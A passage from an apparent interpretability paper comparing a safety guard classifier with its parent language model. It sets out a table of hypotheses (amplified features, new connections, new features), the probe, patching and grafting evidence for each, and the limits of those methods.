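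| Amplified features | The parent's probe ranks texts well, but its threshold fails | Word scores change; more of the effect passes through components that write the harm signal | Same directions as in the parent, with longer vectors | Copying the guard's activations into the parent recovers the gap; so does enlarging the parent's own signal |
| New connections | Harm and policy are readable in both models, but a breach of the policy is easier to read in the guard | A word's score depends more on the policy; connections between existing components gain weight | Some look guard-specific, and are active when two shared latents are | Grafts work below the layer that makes the connection and fail above it; removing either input removes the effect |
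| New features | The guard's refitted probe beats the parent's at every useful layer | Words or phrases that the parent ignored gain weight | Guard-specific, with no counterpart in the parent's activations | Guard's late layers fail on the parent's activations above the layer that computes the feature; removing the latent affects only some kinds of harm |

Word attributions cannot distinguish a new readout from amplification, as the comparison of guards A and B showed, so that distinction requires frozen probes and patching. A strongly amplified feature can also look new if the parent's version was too weak to cross a latent's threshold. Enlarging the parent's signal would help tell these cases apart, because it should close the gap between parent and guard only if the parent has the feature.

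New connections and new features are harder to tell apart. A signal for "this message breaks this policy" is a new feature at the layer where it appears, but also a new connection between old features at the layer below. Researchers could test whether a small classifier can predict the guard's latent from the parent's latents at an earlier layer. But a powerful enough classifier could predict it from the words alone, so the answer depends on how much computation they allow the classifier.

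Grafting has a similar limit. If the cut is before the first layer, every layer belongs to the guard, so the graft succeeds whatever training changed. A successful graft at layer 8 therefore shows only that the parent's first 8 layers supply enough information for the guard's later layers, which may still compute new features.

If patches between the base model and the guard fail in both directions, the guard may have new features, or it may represent the old ones in different coordinates. If only the coordinates differ, a rotation fitted on ordinary text could make the patches work. If the patches still fail, both explanations remain possible, because the rotation might not be accurate for the directions that matter for harm.
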